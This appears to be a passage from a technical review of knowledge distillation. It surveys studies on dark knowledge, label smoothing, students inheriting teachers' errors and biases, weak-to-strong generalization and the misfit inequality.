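Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, tested directly whether the similarities between classes matter. They used self-distillation, starting each student from new random weights, and called these students born-again networks. The main students learned from the teacher's probabilities at T = 1 instead of the true labels.

Other students received less information. For one group, the researchers scrambled the probabilities of the wrong classes, so that a BMW might seem closer to a carrot than to a garbage truck. Another group trained on ordinary labels, with more weight on the images where the teacher was more confident. These are the percentages of errors on CIFAR-100 for four versions of a network called DenseNet:

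| Network | Teacher | Student | Scrambled wrong classes | Confidence weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

All four ordinary students surpassed their teachers in the strict sense, by one point on average. Students trained with scrambled probabilities kept 38 percent of that gain, and those trained with confidence weights kept only 11 percent. These proportions are rough, because when Furlanello and colleagues trained a second student from each teacher with a different random seed, the two students' errors differed by 0.66 points for the smallest network. On the easier CIFAR-10, only five of eight students beat their teachers.

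The experiment suggests that similarities between classes account for a good part of the gain, but it doesn't show how much would remain without a teacher. Scrambled targets still contain the teacher's confidence on each image, as well as false similarities that may do harm. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) repeated the confidence test on CIFAR-10 with two more controls, one that shuffled the weights between images and one that replaced them with random numbers. It concluded that the teacher's confidence is not one of the effective components.

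Another of Furlanello's experiments shows that a student can surpass its teacher and still do much worse than it would have without one. A small network with an error of 30.05 percent taught a much larger DenseNet, which reached an error of 24.93 percent. The same DenseNet reached 17.69 percent when it learned from true labels.

### Poor teachers and hand-made targets

Yuan and colleagues found that bad teachers helped almost as much as good ones, which we would not expect if dark knowledge explained the gains. They took a network called ResNet-18 after a single pass through CIFAR-100, when its accuracy was 15.5 percent, and used it to teach a smaller network, MobileNetV2. The student's accuracy rose from 68.4 percent to 70.7. A fully trained ResNet-18, with an accuracy of 75.9 percent, raised it to 71.1. Using MobileNetV2 as the teacher also raised ResNet-18's accuracy, from 75.9 percent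 to 77.3.

These students also learned from true labels, so they should be compared with students given ordinary training. The poor teacher was still about 15 times as accurate as guessing among the 100 classes, and it may have learned which classes look roughly alike.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it has no teacher. Yuan and colleagues hand-wrote a target that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally, and softened it with a temperature of at least 20 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, this target improved MobileNetV2 by 2.50 points, compared with 2.67 for a real teacher and 0.94 for plain label smoothing. For ResNet-18, the gains were 1.49, 1.32 and 1.39 points, in the same order. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, a real teacher was slightly better than the hand-written target for all four networks tested.

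The hand-made target contains nothing about an image except its label, so the gain from training on it can't come from a teacher's quirks. But a network might gain two points from regularisation when it trains on the hand-made target, and also gain two points from a real teacher's knowledge when it trains on that teacher's outputs. Yuan's results show that a student can improve without dark knowledge, but they don't rule out that students absorb it from real teachers.

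In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) took a position between the two camps, interpreting self-distillation as label smoothing fitted to each example. They treat soft labels as a prior, an initial estimate of the class probabilities that training combines with each image's single label from the dataset. Using the same uniform prior for every image gives the label smoothing loss, while using a separate prior from a teacher for each image gives nearly the distillation loss.

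To test whether fitting the smoothing to each image matters, the researchers chose the temperature so that self-distillation and label smoothing had the same average target for the correct class, about 0.85. Self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison, across three image collections and two architectures. They then tried to get the same benefit without a separate teacher, using a method called Beta smoothing. It ranks the images by how confident a running average of the network in training is about each one, and smooths the labels more where confidence is low. All wrong classes still get equal probabilities. Beta smoothing beat ordinary label smoothing in all but one comparison and came close to self-distillation on a collection of bird photographs. It generally did much worse when the researchers assigned the varying amounts of smoothing at random.

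Knowing which images are ambiguous therefore helps. A network can learn this from its own training, so this part of the gain doesn't require a teacher either, though a trained teacher seems to rank the images better.

### A more accurate teacher with worse students

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) repeated the earlier experiment with handwritten digits. Their first teacher had an error of 0.67 percent, and its student had an error of 0.74 percent. They then trained a teacher with label smoothing instead of dropout, another kind of regularisation. This teacher had a lower error than the first, at 0.59 percent, but its student had a higher error than the first student, at 0.91 percent.

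Label smoothing sets the same target for every wrong class, so a teacher trained with it learns to place each image equally far from every wrong class. Müller and colleagues showed this by plotting activations from the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. Without smoothing, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster, and an image's position in the cluster reflected which other classes it resembled. Smoothing made the clusters very tight and removed most of this information. The teacher can still classify accurately, because it only needs to put each image in the right cluster.

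They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits gives about which of 600 training images, drawn from two classes, produced it. Identifying the exact image would take about 9.2 bits. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, to slightly above one bit. One bit is just enough to identify the image's class, which the ordinary label already gives.

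The digit experiment changed two things at once, since the second teacher also lacked dropout. An experiment on CIFAR-10 changed only the smoothing, and its students learned from the teacher's outputs alone. Students of teachers trained without label smoothing beat networks of the same design that trained directly with it, while students of teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than those networks, and sometimes worse.

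The information a teacher adds to the labels is therefore mostly in the small probabilities it gives the wrong classes and in how these vary among images of the same class. The teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of this information there is. If a teacher's quirks reach the student through the same small probabilities, label smoothing might remove some of those quirks, but Müller and colleagues measured only accuracy. They also caution that the results may differ in translation, where their networks got only about 80 percent of the training tokens right. A translation teacher's top answers contain mistakes with or without smoothing, and a student may learn from them.

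Different teachers probably share much of this information. In *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) compared small and large teachers and found that they largely agree on which classes are alike. On a collection of bird photographs, a small and a large network shared at least five of their eight most likely classes for 69 percent of the training images. They shared all of their top three for only 22 percent, so some of the information may still be specific to each teacher. Larger teachers also gave the wrong classes more even probabilities, which may be why a more accurate teacher is sometimes less useful to a small student.

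### Where the dispute stands

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, repeated Yuan's comparison with a teacher trained on all the data and students trained on varying amounts of it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and the percentage points each method added.

| Share of data | Ordinary labels | Label smoothing | Distillation |
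|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4 | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2 | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4 | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Distillation helped up to 12 times more with scarce data than with all of it, while the benefit of label smoothing hardly changed. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore reject the label-smoothing account. But the students that gained the most did not surpass their teachers. With a tenth of the data, the student reached about 61 percent accuracy, far below the 74.4 percent of a network trained on all the labels. These students gained from data that only the teacher had seen. With all the data, where a student can surpass its teacher, label smoothing gave about a fifth of the gain that distillation did, though that figure is very uncertain.

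This study also compared the models' internal features. In image classification, distilled students had features more like their teacher's than label-trained networks did, especially when data was scarce. Students with different starting weights also came to resemble one another. In language modelling, the distilled student's features were often less like the teacher's than those of a network trained without the teacher. The explanation for image classifiers may therefore not apply to language models.

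*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* found that distillation helped most on hard-to-predict tokens in language-model pre-training. It calculated that the benefit of label smoothing should be proportional to log V − H, where V is the vocabulary size and H measures how uncertain the next token is, so label smoothing should help most on easy tokens. The paper concludes that this refutes the idea that distillation is a form of regularisation. That conclusion goes too far, because the paper did not measure the benefit of label smoothing, and its formula describes only uniform smoothing. The kind of smoothing Zhang and Sabuncu describe, which is stronger on ambiguous examples, could also help most on hard tokens.

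*Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that how much students gain from soft labels depends strongly on how the teacher was trained, and that tasks with few classes offer little dark knowledge. A language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens at every step, so its soft labels could carry much more.

Distillation does more than smooth labels, since uniform targets can't teach a student about a digit it has never seen or make up for missing data. Yuan's claim that a student can get much of the usual gain without any knowledge from a teacher has held up better than the stronger claim that distillation is only label smoothing. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), uniform targets matched or exceeded distillation in accuracy, but only distillation made students more like their teachers. A student may therefore inherit a good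 deal from its teacher even when it would have been just as accurate without one, so we can't use the size of its gain to measure how much it inherited.

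## Which teacher errors and habits classifiers copy

To see what a student has inherited, we have to compare its answers with its teacher's one by one. Stanton and colleagues did this with students that had the same architecture as their teachers and learned only from the teachers' probabilities. In one easy task, they trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits. It was about 85 percent accurate, and they had it label up to 750,000 images for a student. The student gave the same answer as its teacher on more than 99 percent of test images and was no more accurate.

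On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, agreement between student and teacher stayed below 80 percent. Like many of the born-again networks described earlier, the student beat its teacher when it trained on the original images alone. Adding artificial images to its training set made it agree with the teacher more often and lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was much more accurate than the student, extra images raised agreement and slightly raised accuracy. Copying the teacher more closely therefore improves the student only if the teacher is better than the student would otherwise have been.

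### Why students with enough capacity still disagree

The self-distilled students had the same architecture as their teachers, so they could have copied them perfectly by learning the same weights. Stanton and colleagues traced their failure to do so to the training process. After 300 passes through the data, a small student network matched a teacher of the same architecture on only 79 percent of the training images. After 5,000 passes, it matched the teacher on 83 percent.

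Students that started a quarter of the way or less from random weights to the teacher's final weights settled on a different solution from the teacher's, while one that started 37.5 percent of the way along reached nearly 100 percent agreement with the teacher. Giving students the teacher's initial weights did not increase agreement. These students matched the teacher on 77.1 percent of test images, compared with 77.2 percent for students with random initial weights.

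So a student deviates because gradient descent reaches a different solution from the teacher's, and nothing in that process selectively removes the teacher's mistakes. Not all of the remaining agreement comes from copying. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, students trained with the best method agreed with it 86 percent of the time, but students of a completely different teacher often agreed with it nearly as much.

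*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) looks for the same pattern in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It measures how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, and how closely the student's written reasoning resembled the teacher's. On six collections of mathematics problems, the correlation between answer agreement and student performance ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 and was statistically significant for two. Similarity of reasoning did not correlate significantly with performance on any task.

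This is weak evidence that disagreeing with a teacher helps. The correlations pool students of different sizes, and "performance" seems to mean the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which was largest for the smallest students. The students did depend on their teachers. Adding heavy noise to the teacher's logits cut one student's mathematics score from 55.9 percent to 5.9 percent. But a student could benefit from its teacher without reasoning the same way.

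### Weaknesses and habits that no label mentions

Two models can share a specific weakness even if their overall agreement is unremarkable. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for such resemblances in image classifiers. They compared independent students, trained only on true labels, with students that also learned from a teacher. Some of the students with a teacher were trained to match its probabilities, as in ordinary distillation, and others to match its internal features.

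One experiment used adversarial images, which contain changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a classifier change its answer. The researchers designed these changes using the teacher's weights, kept the images that fooled the teacher, and showed them to the students. The table gives the percentage of these images that fooled each student.

| Teacher and student | Independent student | Distilled students |
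|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 44 | 48–52 |
| VGG-19 to VGG-11 | 62 | 70–80 |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-18 | 36 | 43–49 |
| ViT to ResNet-18 | 22 | 22–23 |

To check whether distillation makes networks easier to fool in general, Ojha and colleagues attacked the VGG-11 students with images designed against an unrelated network. These fooled the independent student 69 percent of the time and the distilled ones 71 percent, so most of the earlier difference came from weaknesses specific to the teacher. Students of ResNet-50 were also easier to fool with images designed against that teacher, even when distillation had not made them more accurate.

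A second experiment tested whether a student would copy a useful habit, giving the same answer whatever an image's colours. The researchers taught a ResNet-50 this habit by training it on images with randomly altered colours, but they showed its student only normal images. When they altered the colours of test images, the distilled student kept its original answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for an independent student. A student of an ordinary ResNet-50 did so 74 percent of the time, so most of the improvement came from using the colour-trained teacher. Training on soft labels made by adding noise to the true labels helped only marginally.

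Convolutional networks picked up little or nothing from transformer teachers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet or VGG, builds up its answer from small neighbouring patches, while a transformer, such as ViT, can compare distant parts of an image directly. In the table, the ViT's student barely inherited its weaknesses. In a harder version of the colour test, a transformer teacher raised its student's consistency from 61 to 62 percent, while a student of the colour-trained ResNet-50 reached 75 percent. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the text doesn't describe giving the transformer the same colour training, but several other tests showed similarly weak transfer.

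Most of these students inherited habits from their teachers but were less accurate than them. In one appendix experiment, the student both inherited a habit and surpassed its teacher. Convolutional networks tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape, so they may call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. Ojha and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in the style of random paintings. It relied on shape in 81 percent of such conflicts between shape and texture, but the training left it only 60.2 percent accurate on ordinary photographs.

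Two distilled students beat their teacher but still inherited some of its reliance on shape, and the one trained with more weight on the teacher inherited more. An independent ResNet-18 reached 70.0 percent accuracy and relied on shape 21 percent of the time. With a low weight on the teacher, the distilled student reached 70.7 percent accuracy and relied on shape 26 percent of the time, which closed about a twelfth of the gap in shape reliance between the independent student and the teacher. With a high weight, it reached 61.5 percent accuracy and relied on shape 50 percent of the time, which closed nearly half of the gap.

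### How a habit can reach images the student never saw

Ojha and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A linear classifier with m inputs chooses between two classes by the sign of w · x + b. A student that learns only from labels can use any weights that give the right signs, and there are usually infinitely many. A distilled student has to match the teacher's value of w · x + b, which reflects how far each example lies from the teacher's decision boundary. Since there are m weights and one constant, m + 1 suitably independent examples determine all of them. The student then copies the teacher's boundary everywhere, including where it saw no examples.

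Real networks do this only approximately. The researchers trained a teacher on grey digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, and gave the student only the grey ones. On coloured digits, a measure of overlap between the student's and teacher's decision regions was 0.42 for an independent student and 0.67 for the distilled one, and accuracy was 73 percent for the independent student and 92 percent for the distilled one. Both students were about 99 percent accurate on grey digits, so a developer who tested only those would not have noticed that the distilled student had inherited anything.

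This can make distillation an efficient way to pass on robustness. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) cites an example from particle physics, where students became more robust to a change in the observer's speed by learning from a teacher designed to ignore it. Stanton and colleagues cite *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2020) among work that uses distillation to make students harder to fool. Distillation also passes on the teacher's blind spots, so the benefit depends on having the right teacher.

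### Unequal gains

A student can become more accurate on average while improving less on some groups than on others. Ojha and colleagues tested this with networks that classified faces as male or female. They chose the student's training images so that a student trained without the teacher would be roughly equally accurate for all seven racial groups. The teacher's training set had 4,000 faces from each of six groups and none from the seventh. The teacher was more accurate overall than the student trained without it, but did relatively badly on the missing group.

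The distilled student trained on the same images as the independent one. Its overall accuracy rose, but it gained less on the group missing from the teacher's training, which created a gap that the independent student didn't have. Accuracy didn't necessarily fall for any group, but a developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement and missed the gap. Ojha and colleagues connect this to *Teacher's pet* (2021) by Lukasik and colleagues, which found that the gains from distillation may be uneven across subcategories.

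*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which, if the teacher misses part of the task's structure, the student can keep getting closer to the teacher while its true error stops falling. The usual distillation loss measures only the distance to the teacher, so training appears to be going well.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* is the largest study of which of a teacher's answers a student copies. It covers 4,189 models trained on images, audio and text. In the self-distillation experiments, every model started from the same weights as its teacher. One kind of control had no teacher and saw the data in a different order. The other kind used the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform target, which amounts to label smoothing.

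The study gave the teacher a weight ξ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and the true labels the remaining weight. It mostly used a temperature of 1. The table gives results for the first teacher on each task, using the weight that worked best for each entry. Tiny-ImageNet appears twice because the researchers trained a second set of models on randomly distorted images.

| Task | Accuracy, no teacher | Accuracy, uniform target | Accuracy, distilled | Agreement with teacher, no teacher | Agreement with teacher, distilled |
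|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.2 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.5 | 60.7 | 60.5 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, distorted | 64.0 | 65.7 | 64.4 | 80.4 | 86.4 |
| Spoken commands | 87.0 | 89.2 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 88.6 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 57.4 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 68.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 76.5 |

The uniform target gave the best accuracy in four of the six rows. Distillation did best on Shakespeare and on ImageNet, where the teacher was much more accurate than the student. In every row, distilled students agreed with the teacher more than the no-teacher controls did, but the difference was tiny in the first two.

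The researchers then split the agreement into two parts:

Δ_right = share of the teacher's right answers that the student repeats − the same share for the best control

Δ_wrong = share of the teacher's wrong answers that the student repeats − the same share for the best control

A student repeats a teacher's wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. The study uses the term negative asymmetric transfer for cases where distillation increases the student's agreement with the teacher more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. It found this in nearly all the cases where distillation clearly made students more like their teachers. On the Shakespeare data, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points on the teacher's wrong answers and by just over 2 on its right ones. Widening the student from 10 percent of the teacher's width to full width multiplied the rise on right answers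 by about 2.4 and the rise on wrong answers by more than 5.

The two versions of Tiny-ImageNet help explain when students copy their teacher's errors. The ordinary teacher gave the correct label for 99.98 percent of its training images, and Δ_wrong was only about 0.2 points. The teacher trained on distorted images was more accurate on new images but matched only 84 percent of its training labels, and Δ_wrong was about 12 points. A teacher that has memorized its training labels makes few mistakes on those images, so a student trained on the same images has few mistakes to copy, even if the teacher makes many on new ones.

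Higher temperatures reduced the transfer. On Shakespeare with a smaller student, the largest Δ_wrong fell from 6.3 points at T = 1 to 2.2 at T = 4, and the largest Δ_right fell from 1.9 to 0.1. But the student's ranking of all the characters moved closer to the teacher's, so it copied more about unlikely characters and less about the top choice. Some of the decline may be due to the loss given in the paper's methods, which lacks the usual factor T². Without that factor, a higher temperature also weakens the teacher's influence.

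### How the loss passes on a mistake

The study explains the copying with the gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes each logit. Let q be the student's probabilities, p the teacher's and y the true label. At T = 1, the gradient for class k is

∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − (1 − ξ) · yₖ − ξ · pₖ

For a wrong class, yₖ is zero and this becomes qₖ − ξ · pₖ. Training therefore lowers the student's probability for that class only as far as ξ · pₖ. With a uniform target, this limit is the same for every wrong class, so the loss doesn't favour any particular mistake.

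Suppose the teacher gives the right class a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class 0.6. With a teacher weight of ξ = 0.9, the student's targets are 0.37 for the right class and 0.54 for the wrong one, so it learns the mistake. With ξ = 0.5, the targets are 0.65 and 0.30, so it learns the right class. If ξ is below one half, the right class always has the highest target, however confident the teacher is in its mistake. The student can still learn some of the teacher's wrong similarities between classes, which may lead both models to make the same mistakes on new images.

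This explains how a student picks up a teacher's mistake, but not why mistakes should pass on more readily than right answers, since the teacher's probability enters the formula in the same way for both. Part of the reason may be that every model already learns the right answers from the true labels, so the teacher adds little there, while only the teacher's own student learns its particular mistakes.

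### Whether students really favour mistakes

The asymmetry could also be a ceiling effect. Models that classify well already agree on most of their right answers, but their mistakes can differ. If agreement starts at 95 percent on right answers and 40 percent on wrong ones, it can rise by only 5 points on right answers but by 60 on wrong ones. Ojha and colleagues raised a similar point about their own results. In one of their comparisons, agreement between teacher and student rose by 1.6 points from 75.6 percent on ordinary photographs, and by 7.1 points from 21.7 percent on repainted ones.

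The controls in *A Functional Perspective* don't resolve this objection. Subtracting a control's agreement removes the resemblance that comes from general competence, but it doesn't correct for the unequal room agreement has to rise on right and wrong answers. The main results report the change on each, but not the starting levels.

The published totals allow a rough check for the teacher trained on distorted images. The independent control agreed with it on 80.4 percent of test images, and each was about 64 percent accurate. These figures imply that the control repeated at least 85 percent of the teacher's right answers and at most 73 percent of its wrong ones. Agreement therefore had at least 1.8 times as much room to rise on the teacher's wrong answers as on its right ones.

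Distillation with ξ = 0.9 raised total agreement by 6 points. If agreement on wrong answers rose by 12 points, agreement on right answers must have risen by about 2.6. The next table shows how much of the remaining disagreement these increases removed under three possible starting levels of agreement.

| Starting agreement on right answers | Starting agreement on wrong answers | Disagreement removed on right answers | Disagreement removed on wrong answers |
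|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 67% | 22% | 36% |
| 92% | 60% | 33% | 30% |
| 95% | 55% | 52% | 26% |

If the control started at 88 percent on right answers, distillation favoured mistakes even after allowing for the ceiling, but if it started at 95 percent, distillation favoured right answers. Both starting points are consistent with the totals, so the claim that students preferentially copy mistakes remains unproven. The weaker claim that they copy specific mistakes still holds, because the distilled students repeated more of them than the controls did.

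The same figures show how a student can improve while repeating more of its teacher's mistakes. Out of 1,000 test images, the distilled student repeated about 17 more of the teacher's right answers than the control did, and about 43 more of its wrong ones. Its accuracy was only about 2 images higher, so about 15 of the extra shared mistakes must have replaced right answers, and the other 28 or so replaced different mistakes. The distilled student scored 64.2 percent, slightly above its teacher's 63.9, but the control scored 64.0 without any help, so imitation can explain little of that lead.

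### Errors that researchers planted

Planting an error in the teacher avoids some of these problems, because we know what to look for and the controls should not make the same mistake more often. *A Functional Perspective* trained a Shakespeare model on text with every "the" changed to "tha". The students learned from both this teacher and the original text. The paper then counted how often each model completed "th" as "the" and as "tha".

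| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| No-teacher control | 106 | 665 |
| Student, ξ = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, ξ = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, ξ = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The control's 106 cases presumably include many correct beginnings of words such as "that". Compared with this baseline, the student picked up none of the teacher's excess at ξ = 0.1, about a quarter at 0.5 and 95 percent at 0.9. Results were similar with two other altered teachers. So true labels can suppress an inherited error, but only if they have enough weight and cover the error directly, as the original text did here. The experiment doesn't test the supposed preference for mistakes, because the teacher had no comparable right answer that it alone could supply.

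The direction of the divergence can also affect whether a student copies an error. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted an error in a language model that taught by on-policy distillation. The teacher cut a list short after its seventh item in 2.25 percent of test samples. After 84 training steps, students trained with the forward divergence KL(p ‖ q) made this error in about 1.5 percent of samples. Students trained with the reverse divergence KL(q ‖ p) never made it in 6,400 samples.

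That supports the earlier suggestion that a rare quirk might not reach a student that never tries it. But the result covers only one error and a short training run, and we can't tell from it whether reverse divergence would also block a habit the student already shows occasionally.

### Better students with their teachers' mistakes

Neither experiment with planted errors shows whether the students beat their teachers. Agarwal and colleagues measured both whether students beat their teachers and whether they shared their mistakes. Their networks decide whether a jet, a spray of particles formed in a collider, came from a top quark or a lighter particle. The researchers paired six teachers with five smaller students and trained every pair the same way, with a weight of 0.7 on the teacher and 0.3 on the true labels.

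All five students of the weakest teacher, a network called ParT, beat it. ParT had a 0.98571 probability of giving a random top-quark jet a higher score than a random background jet, and its students had probabilities between 0.98607 and 0.98643. These differences are small but larger than the variation between repeated runs. Two of the students would have beaten ParT without a teacher. The other three scored below it when trained alone, so they needed its help to surpass it. True labels probably helped too, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

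Agarwal and colleagues also found that students copied their teachers closely, including mistakes that only their own teacher made. The difficulty of the jets alone probably doesn't explain those mistakes, because the other teachers classified the same jets correctly. If the finding holds for ParT's five students specifically, they surpassed their teacher while repeating some of the mistakes that only ParT made among the teachers.

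## Students trained by weaker teachers or by many teachers

A student has the most room to surpass its teacher when it starts out more capable. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained such students at OpenAI to study a safety problem, which is that people may one day have to supervise AI models more capable than themselves. Small language models played the part of the people. Larger students almost always beat them, and the researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization. Each experiment had three steps:

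1. A small pretrained model learned a task from true labels and then labelled new examples.
2. A larger pretrained model trained on those labels alone.
3. Another copy of the larger model trained on true labels, to show what the student could have achieved.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest. The table shows the performance gap recovered, where 100 percent would mean that the student did as well as if it had been trained on true labels.

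| Task | What the models predicted | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which of several responses people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

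The effect also appeared in image classification. AlexNet, an old network with 56.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, labelled images for a classifier built on the features of a newer network pre-trained without class labels. The student reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent for the same classifier trained on true labels.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student learns little from the weak labels beyond which parts of its existing knowledge the task requires. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they trained students from hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly later in pre-training.

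### Which mistakes the students repeated

Students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with their teacher on more questions than the teacher got right, which can only happen if the two share mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right 70 percent of the time and its student agrees with it 80 percent of the time. They must both be wrong on at least 10 percent of the questions, which is a third of the teacher's mistakes. The student may not have copied all of these mistakes from the teacher, especially since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

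Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap, though finding that moment requires true labels. Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

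Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own judgement:

L = (1 − α) · CE(teacher's label, q) + α · CE(student's own answer, q)

Again, q is the student's probabilities, and the student's own answer is the class to which it currently gives the highest probability. If the teacher puts all its probability on a different class, the student's own answer gets the higher target once α exceeds one half. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. Agreement with the teacher fell, mainly because the student repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few cases the student matched the true labels better than the labels it was trained on, even though the true labels were not used in its training.

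With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, and it lowered accuracy on some datasets. It reinforces whatever the student already leans towards, so we expect it to strengthen the student's own mistakes and habits as well as protect the student from the teacher's mistakes and habits.

An experiment with artificial teachers comes closest to showing which of a teacher's errors a student inherits and which it loses. Researchers took a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and built teachers that were simple classifiers using only some of those features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly. When trained on a teacher's labels, it became only slightly more accurate than the teacher. When trained on labels that were equally inaccurate but had random mistakes, it became much more accurate than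 the labels.

Finally, they took the labels of a teacher with 300 features and flipped some at random. The student was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips. It was more accurate than the labels it trained on because it didn't reproduce the random mistakes, though it apparently kept the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues also made the teacher trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every question that stated whether the teacher thought the proposed answer was correct. The student then recovered an average of only 0.2 percent of the gap with ordinary training and 4.6 percent with the confidence loss, compared with about 20 and 80 percent on the original questions. The researchers warn that their main results could be too optimistic about students supervised by people, because future models may predict human judgements very well.

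### The misfit inequality

Charikar and two co-authors worked out how much a student gains by failing to match its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that in regression

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + residual

The two errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The theorem covers a student that keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only a final linear layer. The residual is zero if some setting of that layer reproduces the truth and the student finds the setting whose predictions are closest to the teacher's.

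In the proof, each possible set of predictions is a point, and the sets the student can produce form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The teacher lies outside this region, the truth lies inside it, and training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. At that point, the lines to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth, which is the inequality.

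Suppose the teacher is the one from the earlier illustration and the student's features can represent the task and the quirk but not the noise.

| | Task | Noise | Quirk | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Student | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The student and teacher differ only in the noise, so the misfit is 4 and the student's error is 9 − 4 = 5. The student improves on the teacher only by disagreeing with it. If it could also represent the noise, it would copy the teacher perfectly, and both the misfit and the gain would be zero. The inequality describes how much error the student loses but not which errors, and here the student keeps the whole quirk.

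Disagreeing with a good teacher harms a student's accuracy. In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, when a model with poor features taught one with good features, the student's gain in accuracy almost exactly equalled its misfit, meaning how much it disagreed with its teacher. When they swapped the roles, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead.

The match was looser in an experiment on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. For the best of eight teachers, the teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90 and the student's actual error was 1.07, so the residual was at least 0.17. Still, the student with the lowest value of teacher's error minus misfit was the most accurate. A developer could therefore use the formula to choose a student without true labels for the student's training data, provided the teachers' errors are known.

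Later work extended the inequality beyond regression. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proved a version for classification with cross-entropy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirements that the student's region be convex and contain the truth, and derived a formula for the residual. Roughly, the residual is zero when the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced it, and grows with the student's distance from that average and from the truth.

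A student with enough capacity to copy its teacher can surpass it only if something else prevents an exact copy, and stopping training early can do this. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied a very wide network whose random features stay fixed. The network reproduces its teacher if it trains for long enough, but stopping at a good moment lets it avoid much of the teacher's noise, as in the linear models described earlier. Its error can then fall to roughly the square of its teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's could be near 0.01 at best.

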